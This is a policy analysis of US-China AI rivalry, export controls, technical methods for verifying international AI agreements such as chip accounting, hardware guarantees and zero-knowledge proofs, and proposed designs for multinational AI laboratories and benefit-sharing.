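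China also restricts exports in areas where it leads, so the two governments' actions are more alike than their speeches. On 22 June 2026 it banned the supply of dual-use goods to ten American organisations, including two rare earth producers, and barred 46 American companies from government contracts. *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, presents the procurement ban as retaliation for the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology companies as linked to the military.

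### Cooperation and exclusion among friends

Allies share somewhat more with one another than rivals do, but less than we would expect if fear of a rival explained the refusals. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models. The other founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not a member.

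The network's first joint test used Llama 3.1, a model whose weights the American company Meta had already published. The institutes learned how differences in method affected their results, and no member had to reveal anything secret about a model. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024 by jointly testing closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' agreement. They studied how the models behaved, not how the companies had trained them.

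Switzerland's experience shows that a state can be excluded even when it poses little risk of leakage or free-riding. In February 2025 the European Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans for very large AI data centres and compared them to CERN, which is based in Geneva. Switzerland has strong technical universities and one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but a Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries (*Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*).

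The obstacle was Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU. Talks on a framework agreement had collapsed in 2021, and Swiss universities regained access to European research programmes only in January 2025. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs a Swiss AI institute, told Swissinfo that Swiss participation would depend "solely on political choices". He noted that the EU excludes non-members from projects in strategic areas such as cyber security. The Swiss government had not opened talks on joining. Governments can therefore use access to research as leverage in other negotiations, or reserve it for members, even when the countries involved are neighbours that trust each other.

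The United States sometimes restricts technology exports to friendly countries because the technology might pass through them to China. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the rule describes these countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The United States worries that someone in Thailand, a treaty ally, may pass chips on, which is the same kind of third-party risk that Khan's theft from Urenco exposed.

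Allies can also lose access to finished models. According to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Customers in allied countries had only been able to use the models and had never received the weights or training methods. The department was apparently concerned about the models' hacking ability, so neither research leakage nor free-riding explains the order. But a country deciding whether to rely on American models or build its own now has reason to worry that the United States will cut it off with little warning.

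### Companies, rules and domestic politics

Governments may refuse to share AI research simply because they don't own most of it. The American and British governments controlled the atomic secrets they traded in the 1940s. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control their own weights and methods, so an American president who wanted a joint laboratory would have to persuade, pay or compel them to take part. The companies also fear leakage to one another. Even if no foreign government took part, Anthropic might keep a method out of a joint laboratory because Google's researchers would see it.

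Private ownership helps explain why governments discuss incidents and testing, which their own agencies can handle, rather than joint training. It doesn't explain the chip controls, because Nvidia has wanted to sell more chips to China and the US government has stopped it.

The Trump administration also dislikes international rules in general. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. Earlier that year, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, although it was not binding and required no disclosure of research. The administration might therefore reject a treaty with China even if leakage were impossible. But it did agree to an incident channel, so it does not oppose every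 commitment.

Domestic politics probably helped bring the November rule forward. The House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, and ABC News reports that senators also wanted tougher laws. The week before the rule, Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, in which case the wish for good relations had delayed the controls.

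But politicians can also gain from making deals. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought an agreement on farm exports could help Trump after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Voters in farming states gain from selling soybeans to China, while few voters would notice any benefit from a shared AI laboratory, so a politician risks less by being firm on AI than on trade. Firmness on AI may also be popular because voters and legislators fear losing the lead, in which case the race itself partly shapes domestic politics.

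Chip controls are the best evidence that the wish to lead affects policy independently. Selling the chips would reveal little research, the companies want to sell them, and the United States gives up revenue by refusing. The government isn't consistent, though, since it licenses sales of the H200. Some of the reluctance to trade is also China's. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

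The evidence on leakage is much weaker. The measures that would reveal the most would also help China most in catching up and need the most cooperation from private companies, and any of these three reasons would lead governments to avoid joint work on frontier models. There is also no refusal to study, because neither government has publicly proposed such work. Officials may have privately dismissed the idea because of leakage, or may never have considered it.

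The planned exchange of testing practices could better distinguish between the explanations. Government institutes own many of their test methods, so private ownership is less of an obstacle. A general method for testing models would also do little to help China catch up. If the exchange failed because American officials feared what the tests would reveal, that would be fairly direct evidence that leakage matters.

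Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for their meeting, according to *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources* (Patrick, 2026). But tariffs may take up much of the meeting, because the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

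## Technical research on verification

Neither Washington nor Beijing can check the promise on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen meeting. A state considering a joint laboratory would want to check at least three promises by its partner: to contribute its share, not to secretly train a large model of its own, and not to use what it learns in other projects.

### Which promises can a partner prove?

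Members' contributions are the easiest part of a sharing agreement to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares five families of AI agreements and concludes that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources. International institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. This lets members count money, chips and researchers. They could also test a method that a partner contributed by training one small model with it and another without it, but the test wouldn't show whether the partner had withheld a better one.

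A promise not to train a large model is harder to check, because the partner has to show that no such training is happening anywhere on its territory. But large training runs need many chips, so a state that can account for all its chips could hardly hide a run. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

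Nobody has a comparable method for checking that a partner isn't reusing shared knowledge. Suppose a rival's engineers learn at the laboratory how to train a model with a third less computing power. They can't give the method back, inspectors can't count how many people know it, and the engineers can use it in their own country on ordinary equipment. An unusually efficient model from the rival wouldn't prove reuse, because its engineers may have found a similar method themselves. Inspectors could find out only by reading the rival's private training code, which would leak the rival's secrets to the leader.

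An owner can sometimes mark model weights to make a stolen copy recognisable, but has no such method for ideas. Harack and colleagues therefore consider knowledge-sharing agreements verifiable only if the sending state will tolerate the risk of misuse. They expect better digital tools to help only slightly over the next few years. Verification therefore works much better against free-riding than against leakage through an invited partner.

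### Why inspected states fear inspectors

States may refuse inspections even when these would work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why rivals keep arming, since a state could prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere. But those inspectors would also see other things, an obstacle called the transparency-security trade-off.

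In one model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Suppose inspections deter cheating if they have at least a 60% chance of catching it, and the inspected state is safe as long as they are no more intrusive than an 80% chance requires. Both states would then accept any plan with a 60% to 80% chance of catching cheating. If the banned activity takes place next to other military secrets, the safe limit might fall to 50%, and no plan would be acceptable to both.

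Coe and Vaynman found that without the trade-off between transparency and security, two states can always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could open up completely without harming itself, and both would save the expense of an arms race. A technique that protects secrets during an inspection could therefore make an agreement possible even between states that don't trust each other at all. In Stafford and Trager's model, some bargains also survive imperfect monitoring.

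The historical cases that Coe and Vaynman examined fit this account. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The eventual treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

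A neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state had complied. But American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, and Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections partly because he feared they would help his enemies overthrow him. The trade-off may not be the only obstacle, since Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to agree to arms control.

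Satellite images can reveal an AI data centre and its power supply, but its use is harder to determine. The same chips can train a forbidden model, answer customers' questions or search for new drugs, and states don't want to give up the civilian uses. The building also contains model weights, training code, customers' data and perhaps the work of an intelligence agency. The trade-off between verification and secrecy should therefore be fairly mild for counting chips and severe for examining what they compute.

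Technology leakage from inspections is likely to be worse for the country that leads in AI. If American and Chinese inspectors had equal access to each other's data centres, the Chinese inspectors would probably see more methods that were new to them.

### How the superpowers measured each other's nuclear tests

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out a verification method together before relying on it in a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it yet. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. According to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988), the State Department put the uncertainty of these estimates at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton test could appear to be anything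 from 75 to 300 kilotons.

The Reagan administration preferred a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and send electrical pulses down it. The shock wave destroys the cable from the bottom up, and the return time of the pulses shows how fast the wave is moving. Bigger explosions produce faster waves. The State Department expected the technique to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the Soviet test site.

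CORRTEX was also more intrusive. Foreign staff would spend about ten weeks at the site watching preparations and would have to examine the outside of the canister that held the bomb. The cable could also pick up the bomb's electromagnetic pulse, which reveals details of its design. The Americans designed recording equipment that avoided measuring the pulse, and the two sides could also require shielding. Governments had largely ruled out another method, chemical analysis of the debris, because it could reveal how the bomb worked.

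Senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two governments agreed to explode one bomb at each country's test site while both sides measured it. The terms filled 105 single-spaced pages. The Soviet Union had suggested that each side supply the bomb for the other's site, so that the visitors would know its yield from its design. Instead, each country used its own bomb, and both sides agreed to treat the reading from one of the cables as the true yield.

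Before the first test, in Nevada on 17 August 1988, the Americans expected a yield of about 140 kilotons, according to press reports that Lamb cites, and their seismic network gave a similar estimate. But one cable measurement came out slightly above 150 kilotons and the other slightly above 160. If the yield really was 140 kilotons and the method was as accurate as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about 1 in 300.

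After the second test, in Kazakhstan on 14 September, the White House declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). Lamb was more cautious. Studies suggested that seismic methods could match CORRTEX's expected accuracy once scientists had calibrated them for the Soviet test site. The intrusive CORRTEX method could therefore help improve seismic monitoring, which didn't require foreigners at every test. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

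*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, a company that develops verification hardware, recommends the experiment as inspiration for AI. The closest equivalent would be for American and Chinese engineers to jointly measure the computing power used in one declared training run in each country. A rival couldn't learn how to build anything from that number, just as it couldn't from the size of an explosion. But CORRTEX could measure only tests that the host had announced, and the joint measurement wouldn't find undeclared training runs either.

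Even with better instruments, governments must still decide how much doubt to accept. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, the numbers of inspections that the two sides proposed in the 1963 test-ban talks reflected political judgements. The two sides failed to agree, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

### Accounting for chips and computing power

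The most direct way to look for undeclared training is to account for AI chips. Governments would declare how many they have, where the chips are and what they are being used for. Inspectors would then check whether permitted activities explain all large-scale computing, the approach taken in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the task of locating chips from that of checking that known chips aren't training a large model.

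To locate AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that leave the factories with the number they find in declared data centres, while intelligence agencies look for secret data centres.

The smaller the banned training run, the more complete the count of chips has to be. As a rough calculation, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what a leading chip of 2023 might achieve in practice. A run of 10^25 operations, the highest general threshold among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would take 10,000 of these chips about 29 days. Someone hiding 1,000 chips would need more than nine months. But at 10^21 operations, the lowest proposed threshold,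 one chip could finish in about 29 days. Counting chips can't enforce such a low limit, and each improvement in algorithms makes a fixed limit less useful.

Counting chips reveals how much computing power a state has and where it is, but little about its research. That information would also help an enemy choose targets. Exporters already keep records of sales, and satellites can find large data centres, but no government has a complete account. Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. If those chips were all of the kind in the calculation and worked together, they could complete the run of 10^25 operations in about two days.

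Inspectors would also have to repeat the count often. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so one could be built entirely between annual inspections.

### Checking a training run against its records

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to find out what they are being used for. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking the chips against a developer's records. During training, each chip occasionally stores a "hash" of the model's weights, a short code that changes completely if the weights change but doesn't reveal them. The developer keeps the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later check that the hashes on a sample of chips match these records, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether one saved version leads to the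 next.

Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud tested ways of checking such records on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), and caught many kinds of forgery. But inspectors who repeat part of a training run need the data, code and weights, which a leading nation most wants to protect. They would have to work on computers that can't send any of this out.

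*If you can't trust then verify*, a post from August 2026, explains Naci Cankaya's draft design for a verification system. The design is mainly for inference, when a trained model answers requests. Each answer leaves the data centre through an optical fibre. A splitter with no electronics sends a copy to the inspecting state's computer, which sits inside the building and may send out only a hash. The data centre's owner calculates the same hash to check that the computer is sending out nothing else.

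The inspecting state then chooses some answers to audit. Its computer, in a sealed room, receives the original request and the model's weights, repeats the calculation and checks that the hash matches. It reports only whether the answer was genuine and allowed. The digital signature that proves who made each report could be a weakness, because some kinds of signature can carry hidden information. The designers would need a kind that permits only one valid signature for each message.

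Random audits measure widespread cheating well. If 300 random checks find no violation, the inspecting state can be 95% sure that violations make up less than 1% of messages. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%. But a leak may need only one message. If a data centre sends out 10 million answers a day and one contains a secret training method, inspectors who check 300 have a 0.003% chance of picking it.

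The design is at an early stage, and training would be harder to audit than inference. Thousands of chips exchange results throughout a normal training run, so repeating even part of it could occupy the whole data centre. Newer methods divide the work among groups of chips that communicate less often, and inspectors might be able to repeat one group's work. However, the calculation would have to give the same result each time, down to the last digit.

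### Devices attached to chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a small "guarantee processor" next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case to monitor computation as it happens. The processor could report, for example, that the chip had not taken part in a training run above the agreed limit. It could also block forbidden computations, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to open it.

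Inspectors would see only the report, but the device itself would be close to the owner's secrets, so a state would worry about who designed it. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough, because manufacturers hurry to release them and buyers can't easily judge their security. Rivals could instead design a new device together and justify each choice to one another. If they trusted each other too little for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. A hidden weakness in one would then be useless unless the other had it too.

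The factories would also need inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices. The table shows the chance that such a sample, or one ten times as large, would include at least one compromised device.

| Compromised devices | Testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

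Inspecting a sample of devices could deter a state from training a large model in secret, because the state would have to compromise many devices. A thief might need only one compromised device to copy a model's weights, so sampling, like auditing answers, works better against secret training than against leaks. Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, such as assigning devices to customers at random.

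Engineers have already built some of the parts, including open-source security chips and seL4, a small operating system that they can check mathematically. But rivals have not agreed on a complete design, a factory to make it or an international body to oversee it. No one has measured the cost at scale, and Aarne and Petrie give 5% or 10% of the AI chip's cost only as an illustration. Chips without the device would stay in use for years, so inspectors would still have to count them.

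### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Cryptography may let a state prove facts about its computations without letting anyone observe them. In a "zero-knowledge proof", one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer would first publish hashes that commit it to specific data, code and starting weights. It would then train the model and produce a proof that the final model came from those inputs and complied with an agreed rule. The verifier can check the proof quickly, with a negligible chance of accepting a false one.

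Proofs of training are difficult to use because they take so long to produce. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced one for a small image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took about 0.13 seconds, but producing it took 15 minutes for each training step. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a frontier model is thousands of times larger.

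Proofs for inference are more practical. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun and colleagues, reported taking under 15 minutes to generate a proof that a language model with 13 billion parameters had run correctly. That is far too slow for every answer but might be fast enough for occasional audits. Proof generation may have become faster since 2024.

A proof covers only the computation that the developer chooses to prove, so inspectors would still need to account for the other chips. Proofs also do little to help a joint project. A partner could prove that its private model scores well on a test, which would show the others that it had something valuable to contribute. But they would not have the method, and once the partner shared it, no proof could show where else they were using it.

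Harack and colleagues suggest a less demanding alternative to proving everything mathematically. Rivals would install simple verification hardware in their own data centres and build a separate, shared data centre that both sides had checked. The shared centre would analyse each side's sensitive records and release only the conclusions. Both the hardware and the shared centre need years of work, and each side would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the shared centre.

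### Can rivals develop these methods together?

Rivals are more likely to trust a verification method that they have developed together. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University urges scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work together on independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets.

American and Chinese AI researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Because the figures cover published work, they are evidence that scientists from rival countries are willing to work together, but not that they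 would share secrets.

Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of AI safety research on four risks of working with a rival. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets exposed | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
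| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Testing of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols did best because partners can stick to shared knowledge and avoid sensitive topics. Verification research mostly provides ways to confirm claims about a system without improving the system, and partners can agree in advance which facts to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

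Infrastructure did worse because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models, although partners might notice this misuse. Testing can leak technology because testers look for ways to get the best performance out of a model. They found, for example, that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers now build this instruction into some products. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could therefore pass on useful methods even if neither side reveals its models.

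The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover broad areas that contain both safe and risky projects. Bucknall and colleagues also did not compare the benefits. An agreed definition of an AI incident would carry little risk and help the new channel between Washington and Beijing, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

Verification research also carries risks. A rival could use it to learn about chip designs, or could hide a backdoor in the verification method and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that some proposed devices don't depend on the details of the chip. They also recommend developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

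Their reply on chip designs is convincing if those devices work, but publication is only a partial defence against sabotage. Many people have long suspected that the NSA deliberately weakened the American encryption standard Dual_EC_DRBG. The standard was public, and cryptographers warned of a possible backdoor in 2007, yet the American standards agency didn't withdraw it until 2014. Hidden flaws in hardware can be even harder to find. Rivals would be safer if they published the specification together and each built its own device to meet it, as in Aarne and Petrie's paired processors.

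## Designs for benefit-sharing and controlled access

Inspectors have no good way to tell whether a partner is reusing what it learned in a joint laboratory, so several designs are meant to teach partners as little as possible. Partners receive benefits from AI, such as money, cheap services or a share of the profits, while the research stays protected.

Governments have hardly tried these designs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues write in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI governance still lacks systematic mechanisms for spreading the benefits. Existing programmes are small. For example, the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI, according to Dennis and colleagues.

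### What a recipient could copy

Dennis and colleagues group computing power and training methods together as resources for developing AI, but the two differ greatly in how much they reveal. The table therefore lists them separately and orders the options by how much a recipient could copy.

| What the recipient gets | What it could copy | What the giver can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Nothing | Future payments |
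| Rented computing power | Almost nothing | Access, at any time |
| Use of a model through an API | Some of the model's abilities, by distillation | Access, but not answers already collected |
| Model weights | The whole model, but not the method behind it | Nothing |
| Training methods | The ability to build later models | Nothing |

Money is also the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on anything. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. A company gives up little by promising this while such profits are unlikely, but it may regret the promise later. OpenAI capped its investors' returns, but by late 2024 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract more investment.

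Sharing money or computing power reveals little, but it can still help a rival catch up, because the rival can fund its own AI research and train its own models on rented chips. Computing power is safest to share with the countries least able to use it. Dennis and colleagues point out that the owner of the chips can limit the risk by classifying customers' work to check that nobody is training a dangerous model. The owner can also rent out a ready-made platform for building applications, which is less useful to an advanced developer than direct control of the machines.

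Access to finished models could benefit poor countries. At the start of 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

### Four plans for joint projects

In *Building CERN for AI*, written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a European laboratory. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, mostly for data centres. Britain, Canada and Switzerland would be founding members alongside EU countries.

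The laboratory would have two security tiers. Universities and companies across the member countries would do the less sensitive research, and in-house teams would do the rest, in the upper tier, with very little outside help. Full members would pay substantially more than partial members. In return they would get access to the upper tier and votes partly weighted by investment. Partial members could take part in the less sensitive research and use products that run on the laboratory's own computers. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes, then its access and finally its membership.

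The rules on intellectual property depend on how dangerous a model is. The laboratory would publish the weights of its models by default. It would license the weights of riskier models to vetted companies that help fund its work. It would run the most dangerous models itself and sell only their outputs. Companies that pay for a particular research programme could also own part of the results.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement among "bridge powers", countries that have strong AI researchers and resources but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and would receive licences and access in proportion to their contributions. The agreement would protect what each member already owned and set rules for sharing what they developed together. Those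 rules would have to cover trade secrets as well as patents, because leading AI companies rely mostly on secrecy. The blueprint sets no terms for leaving the agreement.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner countries are divided into three tiers by how much they pay. Higher tiers receive more technology, better chances to bid for contracts and earlier deliveries. The AI project would begin with a pilot, and members would invest more only if it went well. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its allies, which could withdraw if they objected.

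The fourth plan takes Intelsat, the satellite organisation, as its model. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar point to a rule that tied members' contracts to their investment, but only if their companies matched competitors on price and quality. This rewarded investors without obliging Intelsat to accept poor work. Intelsat also gave members free access to its inventions and technical data. MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that such access would suit AI, which has more important military uses, and suggest restricting full access to a few founders.

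Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, while warning that many of the details are probably wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own shares in proportion to their investment, and members would promise not to train models above 10^27 operations without the project's approval. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive some free shares, API access and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. All other countries would lose AI-related trade with the members.

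### Where the clauses conflict

| Clause | Effect on free-riding | Effect on leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in proportion to contributions | Reduces it | Very little |
| A secret inner tier | May increase it among outer members | Reduces it |
| Publishing models by default | Increases it, since outsiders pay nothing | Leaves fewer secrets to protect |
| Licensing weights to companies that pay | Reduces it | Increases it, by creating more copies |
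| Strict vetting of staff | May make good staff harder to contribute | Reduces it |
| Expelling members that break the rules | Reduces it | Deters it, but cannot recover knowledge |

The inner tier in Petropoulos and colleagues' plan protects the research that a rival would most want, but it leaves partial members with less to pay for. The laboratory would also publish many of its safer models, which a country could download for free without joining. The plan offers members other rewards, such as research programmes and computing centres on their own territory. These give a country with strong universities good reasons to join, but they are weaker reasons for a country that mainly wants to use AI.

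Full members face a similar problem as models improve. The laboratory would restrict access more tightly as models became more dangerous, until even the countries that paid for them could only send them requests. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest sharing the profits from selling access among members, which could compensate them. But a government that joined to gain control over advanced AI would have less control when AI mattered most.

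Vetting can discourage both governments and researchers from contributing. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single worldwide laboratory that would select researchers based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international representation. A country whose scientists repeatedly failed the security checks would be paying for a laboratory where they couldn't work. Belfield warns that protection against foreign intelligence agencies could require researchers to disclose their finances and drug habits, get permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones. Many of the best researchers would probably prefer to work elsewhere under those conditions.

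Contributions in kind are hard to value. If members of the bridge-power project can contribute data or staff instead of money, someone has to decide how many researchers are worth as much as a data centre, and each country has reason to overstate the value of what it offers. Sharing returns in proportion to contributions also doesn't limit what people learn. An engineer from a country that paid for 1% of the project may learn the same training methods as one from a country that paid for half.

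The right to leave gives allies in Belfield's partnership some influence over Washington, which needs their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment, but their engineers would leave with whatever they had learned. As inspiration for long-term funding, Petropoulos and colleagues cite the original CERN's rule that members commit for at least seven years. A similar rule would make contributions more reliable and delay departures, but members that had lost interest would keep learning from the project until they could leave.

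### Who would still prefer to stay out?

Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing receive 10% for free, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies. Investors pay for 90% of the shares, so if the project cost $90 billion and eventually earned $180 billion, each 1% would cost them $1 billion and return $1.8 billion.

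| | Share | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $52 billion | $93.6 billion | $41.6 billion |
| Eight other founders | 15% | $15 billion | $27 billion | $12 billion |
| Later investors | 23% | $23 billion | $41.4 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Nothing | $18 billion | $18 billion |

Every country gains from the project, but some could gain more without it. If the United States could build the same system alone for the same price, it would gain $90 billion instead of $41.6 billion. It should join only if building alone would bring in less than about $132 billion, perhaps because allies withheld chipmaking equipment or researchers refused to work for a purely American project. Forethought lists both possibilities among the reasons for the United States to accept. The United States might also want to share the risk, since it would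 lose $52 billion if the joint project failed and $90 billion if it failed alone.

A rival with a chance of winning the race would be much harder to satisfy. The treaty divides half of the free shares equally among countries and half by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive a little under 0.9% of the project, or about $1.6 billion. If its own programme would cost $50 billion and have a 20% chance of winning a prize worth $500 billion, racing would gain it $50 billion on average, after costs. Even if China bought every share on sale, it would gain only about $20 billion from the project.

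China would therefore stay out unless racing also cost it a great deal of AI-related trade. If it bought no shares, losing that trade would have to cost it more than about $48 billion to change its decision. In this example, the threat of losing trade affects China's decision far more than the gift does. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar proposal, under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The strength of such a threat depends on how willing the members are to give up the trade themselves.

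A small country with no hope of building frontier AI would accept the free shares but might not buy any. Investors lose money unless the project earns at least $100 billion, because a tenth of the earnings goes to countries that paid nothing. Countries in good standing get their shares free, so they cannot lose money on them. In return they promise not to train very large models, which is no sacrifice for a country that could never have afforded to. This is close to free-riding, but it is a deliberate part of the plan, meant to give outsiders a stake in the project's success and less reason to steal from it.

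### Can partners rely on continued access?

Dennis and colleagues warn that if a country plans around promised benefits and they then stop, it may be worse off than if it had never received them. The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, on American orders, shows that even customers in allied countries can lose access. International promises are also hard to enforce. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

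The leader, though, benefits from the power to withdraw access, because it can stop serving a partner that breaks the agreement. Giving the partner its own copy of the weights would remove the risk of a cut-off, but the leader could then never take the model back.

The Forethought treaty is meant to solve this by dividing control. The project would encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Each founding government could also shut down the data centres. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the project, but they depend on technology that may not work well enough. A model normally has to be unlocked on the machines that run it, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. Allies would have to notice a seizure and use their shutdown switches before the Americans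 could disable them.

The voting rules protect allies less than they seem to. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, but the United States would hold 78% of the founders' votes until other countries buy shares. The plan therefore also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five allies. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits this second requirement.

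Abecassis and colleagues argue that a project with several members is less likely to withhold AI than a single state, because its members want different things. The argument is plausible for a partnership of middle powers, but less reassuring for Belfield's version, where the United States makes the decisions.

### Would partners copy what they can use?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that companies may restrict API access to prevent distillation, and that this could also block uses with great social value. A hospital system that sends millions of medical questions to a model may look much like a company copying the model's medical knowledge.

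Supporters of controlled access reply that the owner can monitor use, limit how much customers modify the model, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. This is a good reply when the partner is a small country with few AI developers, but a weaker one for China, whose companies could hide systematic copying among requests from a very large number of ordinary users.

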